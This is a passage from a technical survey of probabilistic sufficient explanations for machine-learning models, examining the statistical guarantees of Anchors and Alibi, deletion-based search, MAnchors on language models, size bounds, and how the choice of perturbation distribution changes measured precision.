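The KL-LUCB guarantee applies to each round separately. Ribeiro and colleagues write that the choice is near-optimal with high probability "for each step". A ranking error in some round can make the final anchor longer or narrower than necessary, but it does not make the precision claim false, because that claim depends on the check against τ.

Ribeiro and colleagues state the precision guarantee for the anchor that the user receives, but in their pseudocode every check in every round uses the same δ. With B = 10, a search of three rounds can make 30 checks. At δ = 0.05, the union bound on the chance of a false acceptance is then 30 × 0.05 = 1.5, which is above 1 and so guarantees nothing. The real error rate may be much lower, because many early candidates fall far short of τ and have almost no chance of passing, but Ribeiro and colleagues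 do not derive it. They also do not say whether the bounds in this check widen to account for repeated checking. Running each of the 30 checks at δ/30 would bring the union bound down to 0.05 with a modest increase in sampling, since ln(1/δ), which largely determines the number of draws, would rise from 3.0 to 6.4.

In Alibi's code, the ranking stage uses a β that accounts for the number of candidates and steps, but t resets to 1 in every round. In the check against τ, a search that keeps one rule per round uses β = ln(1/δ), which doesn't correct for the number of rounds or for checking again after each batch of draws. For wider beams, the code divides δ by 1 + (B − 1)d, which is 109 for ten rules and 12 features, but this still doesn't correct for rounds or repeated checks. The check also reuses draws from the ranking stage. Since a rule can win that stage partly through lucky draws, its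 estimate going into the check tends to be too high.

The code also makes the check easier to pass. The published algorithm requires the lower bound on precision to exceed τ, whereas Alibi accepts a rule if its average reaches τ and its lower bound exceeds τ − 0.05. For tabular data, Alibi defaults to τ = 0.95, δ = 0.1, one rule per round and batches of 100 draws. At these settings, 96 unchanged outputs in 100 draws are enough for a rule to be advertised as an anchor at 0.95, although its lower bound is only 0.903.

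This margin probably matters more than the missing corrections. After 500 draws, a rule with a true precision of 0.94 averages 0.95 or better about one time in five, and would then pass. If the ranking stage picks the best of many such rules, the winner is much more likely to pass. A rule with a true precision of 0.90 has less than a one in 1,000 chance of reaching that average in 500 draws. If no rule passes, Alibi logs a warning and returns the most precise candidate it found, so a user who misses the warning may not realize that the rule failed the test.

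Once Anchors or any other search has settled on a set, one can test that set on new draws and ignore the old ones. Because the set is fixed before the test begins, the bounds for a single set apply with no correction for the search. At ε = δ = 0.05, the test takes 738 draws with Hoeffding's inequality, or 59 if one plans to accept the set only when every draw passes. If the set fails and the search proposes another, the second test counts as another attempt, so δ has to be divided between the two tests.

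### Deleting features one at a time

Izza and colleagues search in the opposite direction. Their algorithm starts with S equal to the full set of m features, which always has a precision of 1. It takes each feature i in some order, estimates the precision of S without i, and permanently removes i if the estimate reaches τ. After m checks, it returns the remaining features.

Each check runs at confidence 1 − δ/m. If each check uses new draws, its estimate is off by more than ε with probability at most δ/m, even though every set after the first depends on earlier results. By the union bound, all m estimates are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, in which case the returned set has a precision of at least τ − ε. The correction is for m checks rather than 2^m possible sets because the algorithm makes at most m checks per run.

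With Hoeffding's inequality, each check takes

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

draws. For m = 20 and ε = δ = 0.05, this is ln(800)/0.005, or 1,337 draws after rounding up, and 26,740 for all 20 checks. Without the correction, the checks would take 738 draws each and 14,760 in total, but the union bound on the chance of an error would be 20 × 0.05 = 1, which guarantees nothing. The correction itself grows slowly with the number of features. For an image of 784 pixels, a check takes 2,071 draws, only about half as many again as for 20 features. The number of checks grows in proportion to m, however, and the total for the image is 1.6 million draws.

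The order in which the algorithm tries to remove features affects the size of the final set, so Izza and colleagues first rank the features by sampling and try to remove the least important ones first. When they have an exactly sufficient set, they save time by starting from it, since the features outside it are already known to be unnecessary. Finding such a set requires a logical encoding of the model, so someone with only black-box access cannot use this shortcut.

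They tested the algorithm on decision trees, with sampled checks, and on the random forests and binarized networks already described.

| Models | τ | Average length of comparison set | Average length after deletion | Average precision | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, 8 datasets | 0.90 | 2.4 to 7.7 (smallest relaxed set) | 2.6 to 7.7 | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.13 to 2.1 |
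| Random forests, 17 datasets | 0.95 | 2.2 to 21.5 (exact set) | 1.7 to 8.9 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.13 to 6.6 |
| Binarized networks, 7 pairs of digits | 0.99 | 18.6 to 29.7 (exact set) | 9.0 to 12.6 | not reported | 28 to 345 |

Decision trees are the best test of the search, because a dedicated method can find the smallest set that meets the threshold. On all eight datasets, the average length after deletion was within 0.2 features of that minimum. On *texture* it was slightly below the minimum, 5.3 against 5.4, possibly because the sampled checks accepted some sets just short of the threshold. Izza and colleagues write that the dedicated method was faster, but in their table deletion was faster on every dataset. On *letter*, deletion took 0.25 seconds on average and the dedicated method took 16.35.

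For random forests, the relaxed sets could be compared only with the exact ones. In the median dataset, they were 57% as long. Izza and colleagues also started deletion from a larger set, made up of every feature that appears in at least one exact explanation. On *agaricus* this made little difference. Deletion left an average of 3.4 features when it started from 20, and 3.3 when it started from a single exact explanation of ten features. But on *twonorm* the larger start left 8.1 features and the smaller one left 4.4, so deletion can end with a set much larger than the smallest possible.

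The binarized networks had a limit of 120 seconds per count and 600 seconds per explanation. Every network finished all 100 of its runs except the one that distinguished zeros from eights.

### One pass may not be enough

Izza and colleagues call their algorithm's output locally minimal, but one pass does not ensure this, even with perfect estimates. For example, a model with two yes-or-no features might return 0 for the input (1, 0) and 1 for the other three inputs. We want to explain why it returns 1 for (1, 1), with τ = 0.7 and all inputs equally likely.

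With nothing fixed, three of the four inputs get the output 1, so the empty set has a precision of 0.75. Fixing feature 1 at 1 leaves (1, 0) and (1, 1), which get different outputs, so the precision of {1} is 0.5. Fixing feature 2 at 1 leaves (0, 1) and (1, 1), which both get the output 1, so the precision of {2} is 1. Fixing a feature can therefore lower precision, as it also did in the decision tree, so precision is not monotone.

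Suppose the deletion algorithm tries feature 2 first. Removing feature 2 from the full set would leave {1}, with a precision of 0.5, so feature 2 stays. Removing feature 1 leaves {2}, with a precision of 1, so feature 1 goes. The pass ends with {2}, which is not locally minimal, because removing feature 2 would leave the empty set, whose precision of 0.75 is above the threshold. The algorithm tested feature 2 only while feature 1 was still present and did not test it again. In the other order, it would have removed both features.

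Under the exact definition this cannot happen, because a removal that fails once would also fail later, when fewer features are fixed. (The empty set is a legitimate answer in this example but a useless explanation, since it only reports that the model usually returns 1. A threshold above the share of inputs that get the output anyway would avoid it.)

The obvious fix is to repeat passes over the remaining features until a full pass removes none. Each remaining feature has then been checked against the final set and kept. If every estimate is within ε of the true precision, the result is locally minimal up to sampling error, meaning that removing any one feature would leave a precision below τ + ε.

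In the worst case, each pass removes only one feature, and the number of checks is m + (m − 1) + … + 1 = m(m + 1)/2. For 20 features, that makes 210 checks. With δ divided by 210, each check needs 1,808 draws and the whole search needs 379,680, about 14 times the number needed for one pass. A typical search would need far fewer. If the first pass leaves three features and the second confirms them, there are 23 checks and 41,584 draws. δ still has to be divided by 210, because the number of passes isn't known in advance.

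Repeated passes cannot find improvements that require removing two features at once. Suppose two features each have ten equally likely values, and the output changes when exactly one of them differs from x. Fixing both gives a precision of 1, and fixing either one alone gives 0.1. With neither fixed, 18 of the 100 inputs get a different output, so the precision is 0.82. At τ = 0.8, the set of both features is locally minimal, but the empty set also qualifies. In general, ruling out such cases requires examining all the subsets. They may be uncommon in practice. Izza and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on decision trees in which 99.8% of the approximate explanations provably had no smaller qualifying subset.

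Building a rule up from nothing avoids the problem in the two-feature examples, at least in Alibi, which tests the empty rule first. But it has trouble with features that matter only in combination. For example, suppose a model has ten yes-or-no features and its output depends on whether an even or odd number of the first five are "yes". Until four of those five are fixed, adding any single feature leaves the precision at 0.5. A greedy search that keeps one rule per round therefore has no basis for its early choices, and it ends with about eight features on average. Deletion finds the right five in one pass, because removing an irrelevant feature doesn't change the precision, while removing a relevant one cuts it to 0.5.

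### The cost on language models

Each draw requires a query to the model, so thousands of draws are quick with a small decision tree but slow with a large language model. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) timed Anchors on Llama 3, an eight-billion-parameter language model, as it classified comments from film reviews as positive or negative. An explanation took 513 seconds on average, so explaining all 2,100 comments in the experiment would take about 300 hours. For a gradient-boosted tree model that predicted people's incomes, an explanation took 0.18 seconds.

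MAnchors speeds up the search by reusing rules from earlier inputs. While Anchors is building a rule for one input, MAnchors stores an intermediate version with a precision of only about 0.8. If a new input is similar enough to an earlier one, MAnchors adapts the stored rule by replacing each word with the most similar word in the new input, so a rule based on "best" might become a rule based on "nice". It then adds conditions as Anchors would until the precision reaches 0.95. If no earlier input is similar enough, it runs Anchors from the beginning and stores the intermediate rule.

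On Llama 3, this cut the average time from 513 seconds to 59, an 8.74-fold speed-up, with 87% fewer samples. On Gemma-2-2B, a smaller language model, the speed-up was 4.56-fold for film reviews and 2.91-fold for news articles. For models that answer faster, it was between 1.7-fold and 2.1-fold, because querying them takes up a smaller share of the total time.

The rules became somewhat worse. For Llama 3, their average length rose from 4.3 conditions to 5.4 and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, while precision was nearly the same. On film reviews with Gemma, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13. Yu and colleagues explain that a rule borrowed from an input that is too different brings in unhelpful conditions, so the search has to add others to reach the threshold. Borrowing a rule does not weaken the statistical guarantee as long as the final check uses draws made for the new input.

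Yu and colleagues also weakened the guarantee in these experiments by setting δ = 0.6. By their own definition, a rule has to reach the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, which here is only 40%. They call 0.6 the default for Anchors, but Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.05 and Alibi's default is 0.1. A smaller δ would have taken longer. In Alibi's version of the check against τ, the number of draws needed for a given margin grows roughly in proportion to ln(1/δ), which is nearly six times as large at 0.05 as at 0.6. The number of draws in the ranking stage would grow much less, since with 20 candidates β starts at 14.5 instead of 11.8. An explanation of Llama 3 at 95% confidence would therefore probably take longer than the 513 seconds Yu and colleagues measured for Anchors.

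## Can an explanation be guaranteed small as well as precise?

A precision certificate doesn't limit the size of an explanation. A search can always reach the threshold by adding features, though each one tends to lower the coverage. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives an example in which Anchors may include almost every feature. The model returns "yes" when exactly one of two particular features is "yes". The other d − 2 features are irrelevant. As in the odd-or-even example in the previous section, fixing any single feature leaves the precision at 0.5, so a greedy search may include all the irrelevant ones. The beam search fails on similar examples.

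The hardness results in the first section rule out an efficient algorithm that finds a nearly smallest set for every model and every input, unless P = NP. Researchers have therefore proved weaker guarantees, which leave out some inputs, restrict the kind of model or loosen the threshold.

### Following one path through an unbuilt tree

The certificate complexity of an input is the size of its smallest exactly sufficient set. For a whole model, C_avg is the average over uniformly drawn inputs and C_max is the maximum, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a model returns "yes" only if all ten of its features are "yes". Explaining a "yes" takes all ten features, but any one feature that is "no" is enough to explain a "no". Only one input in 1,024 gets a "yes", so C_avg is about 1.01 while C_max is 10.

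Blanc, Lange and Tan's guarantee uses the average, C_avg. It assumes yes-or-no features and uniform draws, and it allows the algorithm to fail on a share q of inputs. (They write δ for q and ε for 1 − τ.) For the remaining inputs, the algorithm returns a set with precision at least τ and size at most polynomial in C_avg, 1/(1 − τ) and 1/q. The number of queries is polynomial in the same quantities and d. The size limit does not depend on d, so adding irrelevant features to a model does not raise the limit.

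The algorithm relies on decision trees, in which the path an input follows explains the tree's output. If a tree agrees with the model on almost all inputs, the features on x's path will usually make a good explanation of the model's output too. A tree of depth 30 can have a billion leaves, but explaining x requires only one path, so the algorithm works out only the questions on that path. Blanc and colleagues call this *implicit learning* of a decision tree.

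At each step, Blanc and colleagues' algorithm fixes the feature that most reduces noise sensitivity, averaged over the feature's two values, whereas Anchors would fix the one that most increases precision. Noise sensitivity is the probability that the output changes when each feature of a random input is redrawn with some small probability. In the two-feature example, with a redraw probability of 0.2, the noise sensitivity is 0.18. Fixing either relevant feature reduces it to 0.10, while fixing an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged, so the algorithm finds the right features even though precision doesn't initially distinguish them from the others. After a set number of steps, the algorithm checks the precision of the chosen set by sampling and returns nothing if the set fails.

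Smyth's theorem, proved in 2002, implies that if C_avg is small, some shallow tree, of depth at most on the order of C_avg²/e⁹, agrees with the model on all but a share e of inputs. This is not obvious, because different inputs may have small sufficient sets that involve quite different features, and a tree has to start testing features before it is clear which set applies. Another theorem shows that choosing features greedily needs a depth of at most about (D/e)³, where D is the depth of the best tree.

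Together, these bounds limit the explanation's size to the order of C_avg⁶/e³⁰, where e is around (1 − τ)q. At τ = 0.95 and q = 0.1, e is about 0.005, and the bound exceeds 10⁶⁰ features. The theorem is important because it shows that size need not grow with d, but the bound is too large to be useful for any actual model.

### Why most inputs and not all

The tree can be wrong on a few inputs, and these errors may be concentrated on a few paths. With τ = 0.95 and q = 0.1, the proof requires a tree that is wrong on at most 0.25% of inputs. By Markov's inequality, at most 10% of inputs can then lie on paths where the tree is wrong more than 2.5% of the time. The tree misclassifies up to another 0.25% of inputs. For every other input, the path's features have a failure probability of at most 2.5%, which is within the 5% allowed.

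Averaging over inputs also lets the algorithm avoid the hardness results. It can fail on the hardest inputs, and the size of its explanation is measured against the model's average certificate complexity, not against the smallest set for the given input.

This is a serious limitation if the inputs people ask about are unusual. "Most inputs" means most combinations of feature values, and real loan applicants or photographs are a tiny fraction of these. The real inputs could all fall within the share q where the algorithm may fail. The final precision check would prevent a false certificate, but the user might never get an explanation. Blanc, Lange and Tan name the uniform distribution and the yes-or-no features as their main limitation. They do not think either is essential, since Smyth's theorem holds for any independent features and only the analysis of the greedy tree would need to be extended.

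### Monotone models

A model with features coded 0 and 1 is monotone if changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. A lender might want a monotone credit model so that a higher income could never hurt an applicant. For monotone models, there are guarantees that hold for every input, apply to exactly sufficient sets, and don't depend on a perturbation distribution.

The reason is that one query can replace the whole sampling test, and it proves sufficiency rather than estimating it. Suppose an input gets the output 1, and S contains some of its features that equal 1. If the model still outputs 1 when every feature outside S is set to 0, then S is sufficient, because raising any of those features to 1 cannot change the output to 0.

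In a version due to Dana Angluin, deletion then takes one pass and at most d queries. No feature can be removed from the resulting set S, which has at most C_max features. This bound follows from considering the input that is 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. If that input had a sufficient set smaller than S, the original input would also have a smaller one inside S, which is impossible. So S is a smallest sufficient set for the new input, and C_max is at least the size of S.

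When d is large and k = C_max is small, far fewer queries are enough. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number to the order of k⁸ log d and proved that at least the order of k log d is necessary. At k = 5, k⁸ is 390,625, so this algorithm would use fewer queries than deletion only on enormous inputs. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) matched the lower bound with a simple method that needs at most about k(log₂ d + 1) queries. For 1,000 features and k = 5, that is about 55 queries, against up to 1,000 for deletion.

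The method is a repeated binary search. Suppose all eight features of an input equal 1, and the output is 1 because features 2 and 5 are both 1. The algorithm first finds the shortest sufficient initial run of features, which is 1 to 5. Feature 5 must be necessary to that run because no shorter run is sufficient, so the algorithm keeps it and discards 6 to 8. With feature 5 kept, the shortest sufficient run is 1 to 2, so the algorithm also keeps feature 2. The set {2, 5} is sufficient, so the search ends.

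The size guarantee still refers to the worst input, so the smallest sufficient set for a particular input may be smaller than C_max. Gupta and Manoj show that finding it can take at least half as many queries as there are sets of that size, or 37.6 million for a set of five among 100 features. In their example, however, any six features are sufficient and only one hidden set of five is, so those queries would shorten the explanation by only one feature.

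Blanc and colleagues prove that without monotonicity, the number of queries must grow at least as fast as 2^k. Knowing that no single feature can be removed is also less useful without monotonicity. *Certification with an NP oracle* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) cites models for which C_max grows only with the logarithm of d, yet deletion can get stuck at a set containing a fixed fraction of all d features. The paper gives an algorithm that avoids this problem and, for any model, finds an exactly sufficient set of size at most on the order of C_max⁵. The algorithm needs a full description of the model and a solver for NP problems, so it is not a black-box method. The paper also shows that even such a solver would probably not be enough to approximate the smallest set for a given input.

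Monotonicity also removes the weaknesses of the implicit tree. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives an implicit tree that reproduces a monotone model exactly, so the tree's explanations hold for every input and do not depend on a distribution. But neural networks for images or text are rarely monotone in their raw features.

### Linear models and a blurred threshold

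A linear model adds up weighted features and returns 1 if the total reaches a cutoff. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes one with 1,000 yes-or-no features and a cutoff of 1,250. The first feature has a weight of 1,000, and the others each have a weight of 1. When every feature equals 1, an exactly sufficient set needs 251 features, the first and any 250 others. But fixing only the first feature gives a precision above 0.999999. The output changes only if fewer than 250 of the other 999 features equal 1, and by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that is below 10⁻⁵⁴.

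A much smaller change in the threshold can have a similar effect. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for any two thresholds, however close, some linear models need a set nearly √d times as large to meet the higher one. Sampling cannot settle borderline cases, so it may reject a small set that just qualifies and accept a far larger one. An algorithm guaranteed to find the smallest set for an exact τ would have to compute precision exactly, which is intractable even for linear models.

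They therefore let the threshold vary slightly. Given a threshold τ and a tolerance ε, their relaxed problem accepts a set if it is the smallest one that meets some threshold τ* between τ − ε and τ + ε. They write δ for τ and call such a set a (δ, ε)-min-SR. Users can still favor size or precision. Someone who wants a short explanation with a precision of about 0.95 can set τ = 0.94 and ε = 0.01. The result has a precision of at least 0.93 and is no larger than the smallest set for 0.95. A bank that has promised a precision of 0.95 can keep ε = 0.01 and set τ = 0.96, which guarantees that precision but may add a few features.

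For linear models under uniform draws, the search is easy. Each feature's score is the absolute value of its weight, made negative if the feature's current value does not favor the output. The best set of k features is the k with the highest scores, so there are only d + 1 candidates, and precision never falls as k increases. In one of their examples, the weights are (5, 1, −3, 2, −1), the cutoff is 5 and the input is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), which gets the output 1. The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Precision is 1/4 with nothing fixed, 1/2 with feature 1 fixed, 7/8 after adding feature 3, and 1 after adding feature 4.

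The algorithm picks τ* at random from the allowed range and finds the smallest sufficient k by binary search, estimating precision by sampling at each step. The random choice makes τ* unlikely to be so close to a candidate's true precision that sampling cannot show which is larger. The running time is roughly proportional to d/(ε²δ²), where δ is again the chance of an error (the paper's γ).

As δ shrinks, the number of draws grows much faster than in the certificates for a single set, where it grows only with ln(1/δ). Halving δ means handling closer comparisons, so each estimate must be twice as accurate, which takes four times as many draws. For 1,000 features, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula in the pseudocode requires roughly a billion draws per step, compared with 18,445 for one Hoeffding test. Drawing from a linear model takes little compute, but this many draws would be infeasible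 for a large network.

The result does not extend to decision trees, for which precision is easy to compute but the best set is hard to find. Subercaseaux and colleagues adapt an earlier proof to show that the relaxed problem is intractable for trees, even when the set is allowed to be much larger than necessary. Neural networks can simulate trees, so the problem is intractable for them too.

### Fixing the size first

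Another approach limits explanations to k features and looks for the one that fails least often. Koriche and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it from their own group, that did this for feature sets. Their 2026 paper does it for short linear formulas, which also show how much each feature contributes. The formula must reproduce the model's output exactly at x. If a model sets a customer's interest rate at 8%, for example, the formula might attribute −3 points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history.

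A formula can also cover more inputs than fixing the features it uses would. Suppose features are coded +1 and −1, x begins with (+1, −1), and the formula adds the first two features with equal weights. Every input that begins with (+1, −1) or (−1, +1) has the same total as x. If inputs are drawn uniformly, that is half of them, whereas fixing both features would cover only a quarter. For a classifier, the counterpart of the failure probability is the chance that the model's output differs from f(x) on a random input with the same total as x. Koriche and colleagues call this the *relevance error*.

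Minimizing the relevance error directly is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. They minimize the *fidelity error* instead, which is the average of ¼(formula's value − model's output)² over random inputs near x. Each candidate formula has its own set of matching inputs, but the fidelity error uses the same draws for all of them. The draws flip each feature independently with probability e^(−σ)/(1 + e^(−σ)), so σ = 0 gives uniform draws and larger values stay closer to x. The two errors are related by

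$$\text{relevance error} \;\le\; (1+e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}$$

On inputs with the same total as x, the formula's value is f(x), so any failure there adds to the fidelity error. These inputs include all those that agree with x on the k chosen features, which together have a probability of at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k). In the worst case, all of the fidelity error comes from these matching inputs, so dividing the error by their probability gives the bound. For k = 5, the factor is as follows.

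| σ | Chance that a feature flips | Factor | Fidelity error needed to guarantee precision 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 27% | 4.8 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.9 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.27 | 0.039 |

At σ = 0, the bound guarantees nothing unless the fidelity error is below 1/32 (about 0.03). At σ = 3, the bound weakens the guarantee only slightly, but for an input with 44 features, sampling flips only about two on average, so the explanation covers only inputs nearly identical to x.

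The reported errors are too large for the bound to certify a classifier. Koriche and colleagues explained small neural networks on 16 datasets, with k = 5 and σ = 1 in the main experiment. On the eight classification datasets, the average fidelity error of their exact method ranged from 0.104 to 0.224. Multiplying by 4.8 gives an upper bound on the relevance error of 0.50 for the best dataset and more than 1 for the worst, so the guaranteed precision is at most about a half. The true precision may be far higher, because the bound assumes the worst case. A user could measure it by drawing new inputs that match the chosen formula, as with any other explanation fixed before testing.

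A second theorem covers sampling error for all formulas with at most k features at once, so unlike the tests in the previous section, it needs no correction for searching. It requires about 2.9 million draws for k = 5, 100 features, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence. The main experiment used 5,000 draws, which would give a tolerance of about 2.4, too large to be meaningful. Koriche and colleagues call the constants conservative and report that small samples work well in practice.

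They compared two ways of finding the formula. An exact optimization solver proved its answer optimal for every input on datasets with up to 69 features, but for only two of 60 inputs on datasets with 149 or more. A faster gradient-based method took at most 0.14 seconds per explanation and matched the solver's fidelity error to three decimal places on 12 of the 16 datasets. The faster method's theoretical guarantee is much weaker, since it allows an error about 500 times the optimal error at these settings.

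LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than either new method, but its formulas did not reproduce the model's output at x in any of the 160 trials. LIME's advantage tended to be larger when its formulas missed that output by more. Both new methods had a lower relevance error than LIME across the values of k, σ and sample size that the researchers tried. The experiments included only methods that produce linear formulas, so they do not show how the new methods would compare with Anchors.

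## What values should the free features take?

A certificate takes its perturbation distribution as given, but a different distribution can give the same set a very different precision.

Suppose a bank's model approves only applicants who have both a job and a steady income. Of 100 past applicants, 78 had both, 2 had only a job, 2 had only a steady income and 18 had neither. To explain why the model approved someone with both, we fix the job and redraw the income. If "steady" and "not steady" are equally likely, the precision is 0.5. If we draw the income at its overall frequency, where 80 of 100 applicants have a steady one, the precision is 0.8. If we draw it only from the 80 applicants who have a job, the precision is 78/80, or 0.975. At τ = 0.95, the explanation passes only in the last case. More draws would not remove these differences, because each figure is the exact precision under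 its own distribution.

### The main choices

Under uniform draws, the precision is the share of all possible completions that keep the output the same. Draws from the data's marginals pick each feature's value according to how often it appears in the data, but they still ignore dependencies between features, so they can produce impossible inputs such as a pregnant man. Bassan and colleagues call both distributions independent because the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its feature values.

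Conditional draws keep the relations between features. The simplest method is to sample only from the data rows that agree with x on S. If too few rows agree, one can fit a model of the data and sample from that. Bassan and colleagues list several options, including copulas, which join separately estimated feature distributions into one, and neural networks that generate new table rows.

For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the anchor's conditions fixed and draw all the other values from a single row of a validation dataset. This preserves the relations among the free features. But if that row can belong to anyone in the dataset, including people who don't meet the anchor's conditions, this method breaks the relations between the free and fixed features. In the bank example, it would give 0.8.

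For text, they replace each free word with a random word of the same part of speech, favoring words with similar meanings. They describe the results as coherent, but the questions they generated for a model that answers questions about images include "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether language models' explanations of their own answers help predict their other answers. It warns that inserting random words, or letting a language model edit freely, often produces irrelevant or unnatural text, so it instead uses real questions from the same dataset that differ from the original in a few features. These questions are realistic but limited in number.

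For images, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the anchor's regions and paste another picture over the rest, which produces a distribution they call "quite unrealistic". One network still confidently predicted "beagle" when the dog's face appeared underwater, in the sky or on a human body. This was informative about the network, but they caution against using such anchors to compare explanations across images. Other common methods, according to *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), blur the free regions or set them to a fixed value. A fixed value leaves only one completion to test, so the precision can only be 0 or 1.

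| How we fill in the free features | What a failure probability of 1% means |
|---|---|
| Uniform draws | 1% of all possible completions change the output |
| Draws from the marginals | 1% of completions do, weighted as if the features were unrelated |
| Data rows that agree with x on S | 1% of those recorded rows have a different output |
| Conditional draws from a learned model | 1% of the completions that this model generates do |
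| Similar words | 1% of the sentences from the replacement program do |
| Pasted image regions | 1% of the collages do |

### Unrealistic samples

An unrealistic sample can disqualify a good explanation. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, imagine a classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. A few pixels may be enough to settle the answer for every real zero or one. But if the free pixels can form part of a cat or another digit, some completion will probably change the output, so the set fails the exact definition. Amir and colleagues therefore test only inputs that a second model, π, accepts as realistic:

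$$\forall z:\quad z_S = x_S \;\text{ and }\; \pi(z)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; f(z)=f(x)$$

Building π can be difficult. Recognizing every possible image of a zero or one, for example, can be much harder than telling the two apart. Using π also makes explanations harder to compute. Even for a decision tree, finding a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed becomes NP-hard once a neural network determines which completions count.

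The opposite error is more serious for a certificate. A set can pass because the model keeps its output on unrealistic samples, even though realistic changes would alter it. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) cites work by Slack and colleagues (2020) showing that a model can behave differently on unrealistic samples than on real inputs, which makes explanations based on such samples misleading.

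Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, measured how much the choice of samples matters. They ran Anchors on a network that classifies handwritten digits, which gave sets averaging 9% of the pixels, and then tested how often these sets preserved the network's output. When an attack algorithm could change each free pixel only slightly, the sets preserved the output for 97.5% of the images. When the free pixels took uniform random values, they did so for 91.1%. When all the free pixels were set to zero, they did so for only 16.1%. The attack was an easier test than zeroing because it stays close to the original image, while zeroing erases everything outside the set.

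Text gave similar discrepancies. On a task that asks how two sentences are logically related, the version of Anchors that replaces words with similar ones produced sets of words to keep fixed. When the remaining words were uniformly random, these sets preserved the output only 28.6% of the time. On film reviews the figure was 89.1%, perhaps because a few strongly worded phrases are enough to reveal a reviewer's opinion.

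Their remedy is to train the network to output a sufficient set along with its prediction. During training, the network also classifies copies of the input with the free features replaced, so it learns to handle such inputs. With replacement values drawn uniformly, the sets for digit images shrank to about five pixels and preserved the output for 99.1% of images. But this approach can't explain an existing model, and it can reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, the version trained against attacks lost 4.7 percentage points of accuracy.

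### Probabilistic sufficient explanations

Wang and colleagues leave the model unchanged and fit a probabilistic circuit to the data. The circuit represents the joint distribution of the features in a form that makes exact conditional probabilities quick to compute. They call precision under this distribution the *same-decision probability*. Computing it exactly is still NP-hard, even for very simple classifiers and distributions, so their search uses a different quantity.

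Many classifiers compute a score f(z), such as a probability of repayment, and return "yes" if it reaches a cutoff T. The *expected prediction* is the average score when S is fixed and the free features follow the fitted distribution:

$$\mathrm{EP}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z)\;\big|\;z_S=x_S\big]$$

This average can be computed exactly from the circuit, without random sampling, for decision trees and some other models. It also reflects the model's confidence, whereas precision counts a score just above the cutoff the same as a score of 0.99.

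A high expected prediction also guarantees some precision. Suppose the input's output is "yes", and no completion scores above U. Completions that keep the output contribute at most U to the average, and the others contribute less than T. The average is therefore at most U·prec(S) + T·(1 − prec(S)), which rearranges to

$$\mathrm{prec}(S) \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{EP}(S)-T}{U-T}$$

Suppose the bank's model gives a score of 0.9 to applicants with a job and a steady income and 0.4 to those with only a job, and the cutoff is 0.5. If we fix the job and draw income conditionally, the expected prediction is 0.975 × 0.9 + 0.025 × 0.4 = 0.8875. Setting the upper bound on scores to U = 0.9 guarantees a precision of at least 0.969, close to the true 0.975. If we knew only that scores can't exceed 1, we would have to set U = 1, and the guarantee would fall to 0.775.

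The search looks for the set of at most k features with the highest expected prediction, and breaks ties in favor of the set with the greatest coverage. Like Anchors, it uses a beam search, but it computes each candidate's value instead of estimating it, so it has no sampling error and needs no δ. For 784 pixels, a beam of five and k = 30, it evaluates at most 117,600 candidates. Any error in the fitted distribution remains, and the search does not show how large that error is.

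Wang and colleagues compared the method with Anchors on 50 images of handwritten threes and fives, with each pixel either black or white. They used a set of boosted decision trees as the classifier and estimated each explanation's precision from 10,000 completions generated by the circuit.

| Explanation | Digits: average precision | Census data: average precision | Census data: average number of features |
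|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors, τ = 0.95 on the digits | 0.66 | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, limited to the anchor's size | 0.86 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, up to 10 pixels | 0.99 | – | – |
| Exactly sufficient sets | – | 1 | 4.3 |

They conclude that Anchors is overconfident, but they scored both methods on the distribution that their own search optimizes, while Anchors had certified its sets on different samples. The 0.66 therefore shows how little a certificate can guarantee under another distribution, not that Anchors miscounted. The circuit also only approximates real handwriting. The two methods were nearly equal on the census data, which had just 11 features after the researchers removed some.

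### Constraints and gaps in the data

Sometimes we know that some combinations of feature values are impossible, but not how likely the others are. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) studies exact explanations that only have to hold for possible inputs. These explanations can use fewer features, but they can also have little to do with how the model works. In one of the paper's examples, a constraint links two features, but the model uses only one of them. Suppose a model checks only whether a patient is pregnant, and the constraint is that male patients cannot be pregnant. For a male patient, "male" is then a sufficient explanation of the output "not pregnant", although the model ignores sex.

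There can be very many such substitutes. Suppose a model reads only feature 21, which equals 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 20 features do. If all 21 features equal 1, any ten of the other 20 form a sufficient set, and there are 184,756 ways to choose them. Cooper and Amgoud reject an explanation if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. For example, "not pregnant" covers all men and some women, so it replaces "male". Similarly, feature 21 replaces the 184,756 alternatives. But checking that no better explanation exists is harder than checking sufficiency, because it means ruling out every alternative, each of which may require finding an input on which that alternative fails.

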